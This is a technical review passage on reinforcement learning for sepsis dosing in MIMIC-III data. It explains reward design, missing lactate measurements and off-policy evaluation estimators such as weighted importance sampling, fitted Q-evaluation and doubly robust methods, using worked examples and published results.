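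In their continuous-state paper, Raghu and colleagues fitted a curve to the data instead of using the formula. They estimated the expected return of each recorded state and dose under the physicians' policy, then grouped the test data by expected return and calculated the share of each group that came from patients who died. To get a policy's mortality, they estimated its value and read the matching death rate off the curve. The physicians' policy had a value of 9.87 and an estimated mortality of 13.9%, close to the true 13.7%. The best learned policy had a value of 10.73 and an estimated mortality of 11.2%.

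The curve was fitted to the physicians' care, so agreement for the physicians doesn't show that the mortality figure is accurate for a learned policy. That figure also depends on an estimated value that nobody has checked against real outcomes.

Neither conversion is reliable once the reward includes lactate and SOFA. In the 2018 work, the best mixture of clinicians' and learned doses had an estimated value of 12.8, compared with the clinicians' logged 9.90. If survival explained the whole difference, deaths would have to fall from 13 to about 3 in every 100 patients. But faster falls in lactate could explain part of the difference.

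### Seven rewards and seven death rates

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, compared seven rewards using data from 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, divided into one-hour windows. They built the rewards from changes in six measurements: the SOFA score, its short bedside version (quick SOFA), arterial pressure and lactate as signs of shock, blood oxygen, and clotting time. The last two were the most important for predicting death in a decision-tree model. None of the seven rewards, as defined, includes survival.

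Yu and Huang set the reward weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the clinicians' decisions. They learned a policy for each reward design, estimated its return with a doubly robust estimator, and converted that return to mortality with a curve like Raghu and colleagues'.

| Changes that earn a reward | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
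| SOFA, quick SOFA | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Pressure, lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, clotting | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, pressure, lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen, clotting | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own care | −0.029 | 14.5% |

Yu and Huang conclude that oxygen and clotting time can play an important role in treatment. The table doesn't support this, because nobody was treated under any of the seven policies and each mortality figure is read from a curve relating return to mortality. If they calculated each return with the policy's own reward, the seven returns are in different units and do not belong on one curve. If they scored every policy with a common reward, the best-scoring policy may be the one whose training reward was most like the common reward. The 95% intervals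 of about half a percentage point do not account for either problem.

It is also odd that rewarding all four measurements gave the best result, when rewarding only pressure and lactate gave the worst and rewarding only oxygen and clotting gave about the same result as the clinicians. The measurements might interact, but unstable estimates could also produce this pattern. Oxygen and clotting time may also predict death without responding much to fluids or vasopressors. Blood oxygen, for example, depends heavily on the ventilator, which the policy does not control.

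The 5.9-point spread between reward designs is almost twice the 3.2-point gain claimed for the best one. Researchers who can choose the reward after seeing the estimates could therefore report a gain or a loss from the same patients. *medR* recommends keeping mortality out of the reward and using it to judge the resulting policies, which allows every design to be compared on the same outcome. But mortality under an untried policy must still be estimated, and the estimate also depends on the method used, so one large re-analysis varied both the reward and the evaluation method.

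### When nobody ordered a lactate

A shaped reward needs a lactate value in every time window, but the laboratory measures lactate only when a doctor orders it, so the reward depends partly on how worried the doctor was.

Suppose the true lactate of two patients rises from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 over four windows. One doctor tests in every window, and that patient's lactate rewards add up to −4.57. The other tests only in the first and last windows. If the program fills the two gaps with the first value, the second patient's rewards are 0, 0 and −1.99. She is just as ill, but her total penalty is less than half as large, and all of it falls on the last dose even though her lactate rose throughout.

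Filling in missing measurements from similar patients, as Raghu and colleagues did in their continuous-state paper, can create changes that never happened. If a patient's lactate is steady at 2.0 and the program fills a gap with 2.9, the reward is 1.43 lower in one window and 1.43 higher in the next. Both changes are attributed to whatever doses the doctor gave in those windows.

Data are missing not at random when the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) proposes a correction for rewards that are missing in this way. The method uses the steps with a recorded reward to learn a function of the state, the dose and the next state whose average equals the true reward. It then fills in the missing rewards with this function and runs fitted Q-evaluation.

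One study tested its method on 13,943 MIMIC-III patients over ten four-hour windows, with the fall in SOFA score as the reward. It hid 20% to 80% of the rewards and compared each method's estimate with one based on all of them. The study's own method gave the closest estimate at every level, while the errors of the other methods grew as more rewards were hidden.

That test was easier than the lactate problem. The state included the SOFA score, so the hidden reward was the difference between two numbers still available to the method. When nobody orders a lactate, the next state contains only a filled-in value. The method also assumes that, given the reward, state and dose, the next state does not depend on whether anyone recorded the reward. That assumption fails when the lactate entry is real after a test and filled in otherwise, or when a doctor changes treatment after seeing the result.

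A reward based only on death avoids this difficulty, because MIMIC-III records deaths whether or not anyone ordered a test.

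## How can logged data put a value on a policy nobody followed?

Every logged stay has a return, but that return followed from the doses the doctors chose. Researchers estimate the return under another policy in two ways. They can give more weight to the logged returns of patients whose doctors chose the doses the policy recommends, or they can fit a model of how patients respond to doses and use it to calculate the policy's value. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods.

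### Reweighting the logged returns

Let b(a | s) be the probability that clinicians give dose a in state s, and e(a | s) the probability that the evaluation policy gives it. A patient starts in state s₁, gets dose a₁, moves to state s₂, and so on. When clinicians choose the doses, the probability of the whole sequence is

P_b = p(s₁) × b(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × b(a₂ | s₂) × …

The probability under the evaluation policy, P_e, has e in place of b and is otherwise identical, because a patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. Dividing P_e by P_b cancels every term about the patient and leaves only the doses:

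w = P_e / P_b = [e(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [e(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

This ratio is the importance weight, and calculating it requires no model of sepsis. The policy's value is the sum of P_e × G over all possible stays, where G is the return. Since P_e equals P_b × w, that sum is also the average of w × G among patients whom the clinicians treated. With n logged patients, the importance sampling estimate is

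V_IS = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ Gᵢ.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out over many repeated datasets, only under some strong assumptions. One, called support, is that in each state clinicians sometimes give every dose the policy might give. If no doctor ever withheld treatment from patients in deep shock, reweighting the recorded patients cannot show what would happen if one did.

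The derivation also requires the state to contain every confounder. Suppose doctors withhold vasopressors at a pressure of 62 only from patients with warm skin, and the chart doesn't record skin temperature. The untreated patients in the records then do better than patients would under a policy that withheld the drug from everyone at 62. The terms p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) differ between the records and the policy, so they don't cancel, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

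Finally, the evaluator has to know b. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) assumes this, which is reasonable for a computer system that records its own probabilities. Doctors don't record theirs, so sepsis researchers estimate b, and the next section covers the errors this causes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) adds that the evaluator must not use the patients from whom the program learned the policy. The program may have chosen a dose because a few of those patients happened to survive on it.

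### Three patients

This invented example has three patients with two dosing decisions each. The reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, with no discounting. Each pair of percentages gives the probability of the logged dose, first under the clinicians' policy and then under the evaluation policy.

| Patient | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 80% | 30%, 60% | 2 × 2 = 4 | +15 |
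| 2 | 40%, 20% | 60%, 30% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −15 |
| 3 | 50%, 50% | 40%, 20% | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | +15 |

The logged mean of 5 is the on-policy estimate for the clinicians. Importance sampling gives (60 − 3.75 + 7.5) / 3 = 21.25 for the evaluation policy, which is impossible because a policy that saved every patient would average only 15 per patient. The estimate is inflated because these three weights average 1.58, whereas the weights would average 1 over a very large number of patients.

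Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V_WIS = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ = 63.75 / 4.75 = 13.4.

The estimate always falls within the range of the logged returns. Patient 1 carries 84% of the total weight, so the apparent large improvement on 5 depends mostly on her outcome. If she had died, the estimate would have been −11.8.

The effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on this dependence:

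ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 22.56 / 16.31 = 1.4.

Equal weights would give an ESS of 3. Here the estimate is about as reliable as an average over one or two patients.

The drawback of WIS is bias. With a single patient, her weight cancels and the estimate is her own return, whatever the evaluation policy would have done. Thomas and Brunskill describe the same pattern in a related estimator. Its average equals the value of the behaviour policy when there is one trajectory and moves towards the value of the evaluation policy as the data grow.

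Researchers accept some bias because they judge estimators by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. An estimator that is 2 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 3, has a mean squared error of 4 + 9 = 13. An unbiased one with a standard deviation of 10 has a mean squared error of 100. For a single sepsis dataset, the biased estimator is the better choice, though its confidence interval won't reflect the bias.

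### Why long stays drop out

A deterministic policy recommends one dose in each state, so e is 1 for that dose and 0 for the rest. One disagreement with the doctor makes a patient's weight zero. If the doctor and the policy agree on 80% of decisions, the chance that they agree on all 13 decisions of an average stay is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. Of 1,000 such patients, about 55 keep a nonzero weight after 13 decisions, and about 12 do after 20. Jiang and Li note that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

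A step-wise version reduces the loss by weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it:

V_step = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × (product of the first t ratios) × rₜ.

A fall in lactate at hour 8 cannot depend on the dose at hour 20, so a disagreement over that later dose no longer removes the reward for the fall from the step-wise estimate. But if the only reward comes at the end of the stay, as in many sepsis studies, its weight includes every decision and the step-wise estimate is the same as the ordinary one.

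The weights also favour short stays over long ones, which can reverse a comparison between policies. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, gives an example in which episodes are equally likely to last 2 steps or 80. One action gives a reward of 1 per step in short episodes only, and the other gives the same reward in long episodes only. The data came from choosing between the actions at random. A policy that nearly always takes the action for long episodes has a value of about 40, and one that nearly always takes the other action has a value of about 1.4. Their median WIS estimates were 0.02 and 1.98, which ranked the much worse policy higher. This happened because nearly all the weight fell on short episodes, where the better policy gets almost no reward.

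Doroudi and colleagues' remedy is per-horizon WIS, which calculates a separate estimate for each length of stay and then averages them:

V_PHWIS = Σ_l W_l × (WIS estimate from patients whose stay had l decisions).

W_l is the share of all logged patients whose stay lasted l windows. If 30% of patients stayed for 18 windows, those patients determine 30% of the estimate, however small their weights. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) used this version for sepsis. Sun and Tang later used a similar one that rescales the weights at each step among the stays that have not yet ended.

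Per-horizon WIS picked the better policy in the example above. It did badly when Doroudi and colleagues let the policy affect how long an episode lasts, because W_l comes from the logged episodes. Sepsis treatment can change the length of a stay. In Sun and Tang's cohort, survivors spent 45.7 hours in intensive care on average and non-survivors 61.4, so a policy that saved lives would probably change the mix of lengths that the formula holds fixed. The formula is also undefined for any length at which every weight is zero. An evaluator has to leave out the episodes of that length, which brings back the preference for short stays.

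### Fitting a model instead

Importance sampling can also rank a policy above one that is obviously better. Doroudi and colleagues simulated a corridor of ten positions. A step left gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the start, while a step right gives nothing until the far end, where it gives 10 every time. They recorded 1,000 random walks of 200 steps each. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) rated a policy that nearly always goes left above one that nearly always goes right about 95% of the time, because random walks seldom collect the large reward. Each step right in the data still leads one position closer to that reward, and a fitted model can link these steps together.

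The model-based estimate does this explicitly. In a table of states, an evaluator counts how often state s and dose a led to each next state s′, which gives an estimated probability p̂(s′ | s, a), and averages the rewards to get r̂(s, a). The value of each state under the evaluation policy is then

V̂(s) = Σₐ e(a | s) × [ r̂(s, a) + γ × Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) × V̂(s′) ],

and the estimate for the policy is the average of V̂ over the patients' first states. With continuous states, evaluators fit regressions and simulate each patient forward. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that somebody then has to fix the length of the simulated stay. A typical logged length is a natural choice, but it may not suit a policy that would send patients home sooner.

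Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) skips the model of next states and estimates returns directly. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as part of a method for learning policies that must satisfy constraints, such as keeping a simulated car in its lane. It starts from an arbitrary function Q₀. In each round, the program calculates a target for every logged window,

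y = r + γ × Q_{k−1}(s′, dose the policy would give in s′),

then fits a new function Q_k that predicts these targets from the state and the logged dose. After enough rounds, the estimate is the average of Q over the patients' first states and the doses the policy would give there. For a policy with several possible doses, the program averages over them.

FQE differs from Q-learning only in that it uses the policy's own dose instead of the best dose. Suppose the policy would stop norepinephrine at hour 8 for the woman with pneumonia described at the beginning, and Q for stopping is 60. Her target at hour 4 is then 0.95 × 60 = 57, whereas Q-learning used the best dose and got 76. Importance sampling would give her a weight of zero because her doctor continued the drug at hour 8, but FQE still uses what happened to her between hours 4 and 8.

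Both methods therefore use far more of the data, and their estimates vary less. For Sun and Tang's one-hour policy on four-hour data, the 95% interval is 0.26 points wide for FQE and 4.24 for per-horizon WIS. The narrower interval doesn't mean that FQE is closer to the truth, because an interval made by resampling patients leaves out the fitted model's bias. Jiang and Li stress that this bias is in general hard to quantify from the data.

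The bias is likely to make a learned policy look better than it is. If three patients in some state got an unusual dose and all three lived, a model estimated from counts treats survival after that dose in that state as certain, and the program that learned the policy probably chose the dose because of the same three survivals. FQE has the equivalent problem when the policy's dose is rare and the fitted function has to extrapolate. Using separate patients for learning and evaluation reduces the bias from lucky survivals, but not the bias from a confounder missing from the state.

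### Correcting the model with the weights

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the importance weights to correct it. Jiang and Li write it as a calculation that runs backwards from the last decision of each stay:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [ rₜ + γ × Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here ρₜ is the ratio e / b for decision t, and D is zero after the last decision. The bracketed term is the difference between what happened and the model's prediction. If the model predicted a patient's course exactly, this term is zero and her weight has no effect.

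Suppose a model predicts returns of 12, −3 and 9 for the three patients in the example, at both decisions and for any dose. The model alone gives an average of 6. The calculation then simplifies to the prediction plus the patient's weight times her surprise:

- patient 1: 12 + 4 × (15 − 12) = 24
- patient 2: −3 + 0.25 × (−15 + 3) = −6
- patient 3: 9 + 0.5 × (15 − 9) = 12

The average is 10. Patient 1 still has a weight of 4, but that weight now multiplies an error of 3 instead of a return of 15.

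Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator scales the weights at each decision to sum to one across patients:

V_WDR = Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × [ wₜ rₜ − wₜ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ₋₁ V̂(sₜ) ],

where wₜ is the scaled product of the first t ratios and w₀ is 1/n. In the example it gives 6 + 12 / 4.75 = 8.5. Thomas and Brunskill also propose an estimator called MAGIC, which blends this one with the purely model-based estimate in the proportions that minimise the expected error.

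| Estimator | Example | Typical bias | Typical variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 21.25 | none if b is known | very high, rising steeply with length |
| WIS | 13.4 | towards the clinicians' value when data are few | high, but lower than importance sampling |
| Per-horizon WIS | 13.4 | also from holding the mix of stays fixed | high |
| Model-based estimate or FQE | 6 | unknown, often optimistic for learned policies | low |
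| Doubly robust | 10 | none if b is known | lower than importance sampling if the model is good |
| Weighted doubly robust | 8.5 | some from scaling the weights, some from the model | usually lower than WIS |

WIS and per-horizon WIS agree only because all three stays have the same length.

Doubly robust estimators are so named because their estimate will be good if either the model is accurate or the evaluator knows the behaviour policy. This guarantee offers less protection in sepsis, because researchers estimate the model and the behaviour policy from the same measurements, so one missing confounder makes both wrong.

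Even with a good model, some noise remains, because Jiang and Li show that the doubly robust method reduces only the variance that comes from the choice of doses. A patient with a 90% chance of survival may still die, and a large weight magnifies the resulting error. If patient 1 had died, the doubly robust estimate would have been −30 and the weighted one −16.7, both lower than the value if every patient had died. Jiang and Li also proved that in certain settings no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than theirs, so a better formula won't always help.

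### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues used these estimators to evaluate deterministic learned policies on their MIMIC-III cohort. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and estimating its value on the other 20% (3,855 people). The true value must lie between −100 and +100. The unweighted estimates, both step-wise importance sampling and doubly robust, missed this range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimates looked realistic, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that such extreme unweighted results are a reason to distrust the weighted ones too. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate in a plausible range without adding information.

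On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight. Gottesman and colleagues call this the effective sample size, although the usual formula would give 25 only if those weights were all equal, and less otherwise. Even with equal weights, the cohort's 21% mortality implies about 5 deaths among 25 patients, give or take 2. The standard error of the death rate is therefore about 8 percentage points, which is too large to detect any plausible gain from better dosing.

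These 25 were also the patients whose short stays, 3.7 windows on average, raise the discounted return even if mortality is unchanged.

The learned policy's unusual choices only partly explain this. Gottesman and colleagues built the deterministic policy closest to current practice, which always gives the dose that clinicians gave most often in that state. It matched 167 patients from start to finish, about 4% of the test set, because doctors vary so much in the doses they give. Those patients' stays averaged 6 windows.

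Gottesman and colleagues then compared four policies: the learned one, the physicians' own, one that picks doses at random and one that never gives fluid or vasopressors. With the weighted doubly robust estimator, only the learned policy had a fairly tight spread of estimates above the physicians' average. However, the medians of all four were close, and this estimator's values are too optimistic when its model is. They had built that model from the same training patients as the policy, which probably made the optimism worse. With weighted step-wise importance sampling, which uses no model, the learned policy's possible advantage disappeared, and the no-treatment policy had the best estimated value.

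When the policy being evaluated never gives fluid or vasopressors, only patients who received neither at any point have nonzero weights, and they are mostly the least ill. In principle the weights should correct for this, because a very sick patient who went untreated would get a huge weight to stand in for all the similar patients whom doctors treated. But hardly any such patient exists, so the very sick drop out of the calculation, and weighted importance sampling (WIS) rescales the weights of the remaining patients as if they were the whole cohort.

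In an invented example with one decision per patient, 100 of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Doctors treat all 100, and 60 die. The other 900 are mildly ill. Doctors treat half of them, and 5% die whether treated or not. Overall survival is 89.5%. Under the never-treat policy, the 450 untreated mild patients each get a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, everyone else gets 0, and WIS estimates survival at 95%. If the severely ill would all die without treatment, the policy's true survival rate is 85.5%.

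The effective sample size (ESS) in this example is 450, which most researchers would consider excellent. But ESS only measures how evenly the weights fall on the patients who remain, so it can't show that a whole group is missing. The average of the unscaled weights is a better warning sign. It should be close to 1, but it is 0.9 because a tenth of the patients have no counterpart. In real data the weights are usually too noisy for an evaluator to notice such a gap, so the evaluator also needs to check who the remaining patients are. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights.

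### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy is softening, which replaces the deterministic policy with one that gives the recommended dose with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other doses. Tang and Wiens give a typical ε of 0.01, spread evenly over the other 24 doses. No weight is then exactly zero, but if clinicians were equally likely to give the recommended dose and the one the patient received, a single disagreement still cuts the patient's weight to about 1/2,400 of what agreement would have given, so that patient barely counts. Sun and Tang use a softer version, with an ε of 0.1 distributed according to how often clinicians give each dose. A disagreement then divides the weight by only about 24 if each of the two doses has a 40% chance, so many more patients contribute.

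The resulting estimate is for the softened policy, not the original one. Tang and Wiens say the two values are usually close enough, which seems fair for an ε of 0.01. At an ε of 0.1, the softened policy draws at least one decision from the clinicians' pattern in 75% of stays with 13 decisions. This moves its value towards the clinicians' and can make a good or dangerous policy look ordinary.

Softening has a clinical justification. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that a program might show doctors several reasonable doses, each with a level of confidence, and let them choose. An estimate for a policy with several possible doses would then better reflect actual use, provided that doctors chose each dose with roughly the probability e gives it.

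Truncation caps the weights. With a cap of 2 in the three-patient example, the weights become 2, 0.25 and 0.5, the WIS estimate falls from 13.4 to 12.3, and the effective sample size rises from 1.4 to 1.75. A cap of 0.25 would make all the weights equal and return the logged mean of 5. So truncation moves the estimate from the evaluation policy's value towards the clinicians', by an amount that depends on the cap. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) observe in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the right trade-off between bias and variance is hard to judge from the data. Patients whose weight is zero still contribute nothing to the estimate after truncation.

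Marginalised importance weighting, which van der Laan and Kallus study, avoids multiplying ratios. It weights each window, rather than each stay, by how often the evaluation policy would bring patients to that state and dose, divided by how often the records contain it. A disagreement at hour 4 therefore no longer rules out using the data from hour 20. But the method relies on the Markov assumption, and the ratio has to come from a fitted model with no observed correct answers to test it against. Van der Laan and Kallus note that the ratio and the value estimate both become highly variable where the records contain few examples.

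Some researchers, Sun and Tang among them, require a minimum effective sample size when they choose among candidate policies. They plot each candidate's estimated value against its ESS on validation patients and keep the frontier, meaning the candidates that no other beats on both counts. Take four invented policies on a scale where 100 means that everyone survives:

| Policy | Estimated value | ESS |
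|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 5 |
| Q | 96 | 180 |
| R | 95 | 150 |
| S | 94.5 | 400 |

R is off the frontier because Q beats it on both measures. With no minimum ESS, P wins, but its estimate rests on about five patients. A minimum of 100 selects Q, and a minimum of 200 selects S. The cutoff can therefore determine which policy a paper reports, and there is no agreed rule for setting it. Tang and colleagues required an ESS of at least 200 in their factored-action study.

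A policy that meets a cutoff for effective sample size (ESS) on validation patients may still fall below it on new ones. In Sun and Tang's study, 2 of the 16 policies selected with a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour fell below the cutoff on the test set, as did 9 of the 16 trained with a neural network's estimate. Selection also favours policies whose estimated values are high by chance, so the reported estimate should come from patients whose data were not used to choose the policy.

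FQE has no effective sample size to check, and the evaluator has to fit it anew for every candidate policy, whereas WIS needs only one model of the clinicians' behavior for all the candidates. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using WIS to discard the weakest candidates and FQE to choose among the rest.

The surest way to keep the weights stable is to evaluate policies that differ little from current care. Lee, Tang and colleagues did this in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, for a simpler problem than sepsis: the daily decision whether to give a drug that removes excess fluid. They grouped 36,570 hospital stays into 60 states. In 36 states, the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome, so their policy left it to the clinicians. In another 22, it recommended what most clinicians already did.

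The policy departed from common practice in only 2 states. Among test patients who passed through those states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Because the policy stays so close to common practice, its estimate can use far more of the records than an estimate for a policy that changes every dose. But Lee and colleagues gave up any improvement that would have required a larger departure from what doctors already do.

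## Do the offline estimates match returns that were actually logged?

Doctors have never followed a learned sepsis policy for a whole cohort, so nobody can compare its estimated value with real returns. But the records do contain returns from the doctors' own policies, so a researcher can set those aside, estimate them from other patients' records, and measure the error. The size of the error depends heavily on how the researcher models the clinicians' decisions.

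### Why the clinicians' policy has to be a set of probabilities

An importance weight divides by the probability that clinicians would have given the logged dose. Charts don't record this probability, so researchers fit a model that takes a patient's state and returns a probability for each of the 25 dose combinations.

A model of doctors' dosing can predict doses well and still give bad weights. Suppose that in some state doctors give no vasopressor to 55% of patients and a low dose to the other 45%. An accurate model estimates those probabilities, while an overconfident one estimates 95% and 5%. No vasopressor is the most likely choice under both models, so their top predictions are right equally often. But if the evaluation policy always gives the low dose, a patient who got it has a ratio of 1 / 0.45 = 2.2 under the accurate model and 1 / 0.05 = 20 under the overconfident one.

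The weights therefore need calibration. When a model assigns a dose a probability of 30%, doctors should have given that dose about 30% of the time.

Errors also multiply over a stay. If a model puts every probability 10% too low, the weight of a 13-decision stay is 3.9 times its correct value (1 / 0.9¹³). If this happened to every patient, weighted importance sampling (WIS) would cancel the error by dividing by the sum of the weights. WIS does not cancel errors that differ between patients, such as when a model is less accurate for the sickest.

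### How a small error in the probabilities grows

Raghu and colleagues measured this effect in their 2018 work on estimating behaviour policies, starting with a simulated navigation task. An agent takes 15 steps on a flat map. At each step it moves one unit in one of four directions or stays put, and random noise shifts its position. It starts in the top left corner and receives a reward near the top right and a penalty near the bottom left.

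The researchers had written the behaviour policy, so they knew the true probability of each action in each state. They then estimated these probabilities from recorded moves with a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the recorded states most similar to the current one and counts how often each action followed them. Changing the number of neighbours and the amount of data made the model more or less accurate.

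An average error of 0.06 in the action probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%, probably because errors compound across steps. If five actions are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.20. A model that estimated 0.14 at every step would make each ratio 1.43 times too large and the product of 15 ratios about 210 times too large. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but they can still give a few trajectories far too much weight. Raghu and colleagues measured the shift against WIS with the true probabilities, so the ordinary noise of WIS adds to it.

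### Four models of the same doctors

Raghu and colleagues compared four models of clinicians' treatment decisions in sepsis: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; a neural network; and a fast approximate version of nearest neighbours. The state was a single vector joining the current time window and the three before it.

They scored each model by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the vasopressor example, the overconfident model's distance from the true probabilities is 0.40.

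| Model of the clinicians | SOFA 0–4 | SOFA 5–9 | SOFA 10–13 | SOFA 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| Neural network | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.399 | 0.426 |
| Random forest | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.337 |
| Logistic regression | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.309 | 0.356 |

Nearest neighbours came closest in every band. The neural network was slightly better than the other two models for patients with scores below 10 and clearly the worst above that, where there are fewer patients to learn from. Its error for the sickest patients is about as large as that of the overconfident model in the example. Learned policies have also made their strangest recommendations for these patients.

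The comparison may favour the winning model because the reference is also a nearest-neighbour estimate. Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities of giving each dose, so for each of 500 test states, Raghu and colleagues found the 150 most similar states in the test set and treated the doses given there as the truth. They gave double weight to nine features, such as SOFA score and lactate, when measuring similarity. If doctors treat two nearly identical patients very differently for a good reason, the reference and the winning model both blur the difference, and this shared error is counted as agreement.

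Even a perfect model would not have a distance of zero, because the doses of 150 patients are only a sample. If doctors chose among six doses with probabilities between 5% and 50%, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.06.

Later researchers have mostly followed this advice. Sun and Tang used nearest neighbours for all their value estimates because a neural network's probabilities gave low effective sample sizes. They considered calibration when choosing this type of model, but picked its settings by the area under the ROC curve, which measures only ranking. Halving every probability would double every ratio without changing that area. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports both ranking and calibration error for decision trees that predict sepsis treatment, averaged over 50 splits of the data. It also reserves a fifth of the training patients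 for validation and calibration.

### When estimated probabilities beat the true ones

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimated action probabilities can work better than the exact ones, so a model of the doctors' choices may not need to return their exact probabilities.

Suppose doctors choose between doses A and B by tossing a coin. By chance, 60 of 100 patients get A, and 54 of them live. Importance sampling estimates the value of always giving A by weighting each of these 60 patients by 1 divided by the probability of getting A. The true probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 2. With a reward of 1 for survival, the estimate is 54 × 2 / 100 = 1.08, or 108% survival. The observed frequency of 0.6 gives a weight of 1.67 and an estimate of 0.90, which is the survival rate of the patients who got A. The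 observed frequency works better here because it corrects for the fact that more than half of this group happened to get A.

WIS would also give 0.90 here, because dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the same imbalance. Hanna and colleagues found that estimated probabilities improved ordinary, weighted and doubly robust estimates in a small grid task, but made little difference to WIS in a task with continuous movement.

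The improvement depends on estimating the probabilities from the same trajectories whose returns are weighted. In the grid task, probabilities estimated from a separate dataset gave larger errors than the true probabilities when there was little data, and the errors approached those of the true probabilities only as the data grew. Sun and Tang met this condition by fitting a separate nearest-neighbour model to each of the training, validation and test sets.

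The model still has to be well calibrated. Hanna and colleagues simulated agents that chose actions from the same state the model was given, whereas doctors see things the state leaves out. Their experiments with simulated robots also show that the estimates are sensitive to the choice of model. In one experiment, the neural network that best predicted held-out actions gave value estimates with a mean squared error about a third higher than a smaller network's. As training went on, the estimated value of the same policy drifted from too high to too low.

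*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that estimating an agent's action probabilities from its past states and actions and its current state lowers the variance of importance sampling in large samples, even if the agent ignored its past. It also adds bias, which can grow exponentially with the number of decisions and matters most when there is little data. Using the history doesn't change the large-sample variance of a doubly robust estimator if its fitted model is correct, and it makes estimates from marginalised importance weighting worse.

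Sepsis data resemble the small-sample case because each stay has about 13 decisions and a few patients receive most of the weight. But the theory assumes that the true policy depends only on the current state, and doctors also respond to trends. A model of the doctors that ignored history would be wrong, so the stacked state in Raghu and colleagues' work seems the better choice despite its bias.

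### Checking the estimate against returns that were set aside

Raghu and colleagues then ran the most direct test of these estimators on real sepsis patients. It works as follows.

1. Split the patients into two groups.
2. Estimate the dosing pattern of the doctors who treated group 1. This is the evaluation policy.
3. Estimate the dosing pattern of the doctors who treated group 2. This is the behaviour policy.
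4. Reweight the logged returns of group 2 to estimate the value of group 1's policy.
5. Take the plain average of group 1's logged returns. Group 1's doctors followed group 1's policy, so this is an on-policy estimate and needs no weights.
6. Compare the two numbers.

If group 1's returns averaged 10.0 and the estimate from group 2 were 11.5, the error would be 1.5 and the squared error 2.25. To see how much the estimate varies by chance, Raghu and colleagues drew 200 patients from group 2, calculated the estimate, and repeated this 500 times. They report the mean of the squared errors.

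They split the patients in two ways. The random split puts half the patients in each group, so the doctors' policies in the two groups should differ only by chance. The estimated policies were about 0.09 apart in total variation distance. The vasopressor split is designed to make the policies differ. Group 1 is a random half of the patients who never received a vasopressor, and group 2 is everyone else. The estimated policies for these groups were about 0.29 apart.

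The table gives mean squared errors, with their square roots in brackets to show the typical size of an error. Raghu and colleagues averaged the WIS results over 50 pairs of groups and the doubly robust results over 10. Both estimators are per-horizon versions, which treat each length of stay separately.

| Estimator | Model of the clinicians | Random split | Vasopressor split |
|---|---|---|---|
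| WIS | nearest neighbours | 2.48 (1.6) | 2.04 (1.4) |
| WIS | neural network | 4.04 (2.0) | 4.65 (2.2) |
| Weighted doubly robust | nearest neighbours | 2.04 (1.4) | 3.90 (2.0) |
| Weighted doubly robust | neural network | 2.02 (1.4) | 3.90 (2.0) |
| Fitted value model alone | none | 0.177 (0.4) | 3.87 (2.0) |

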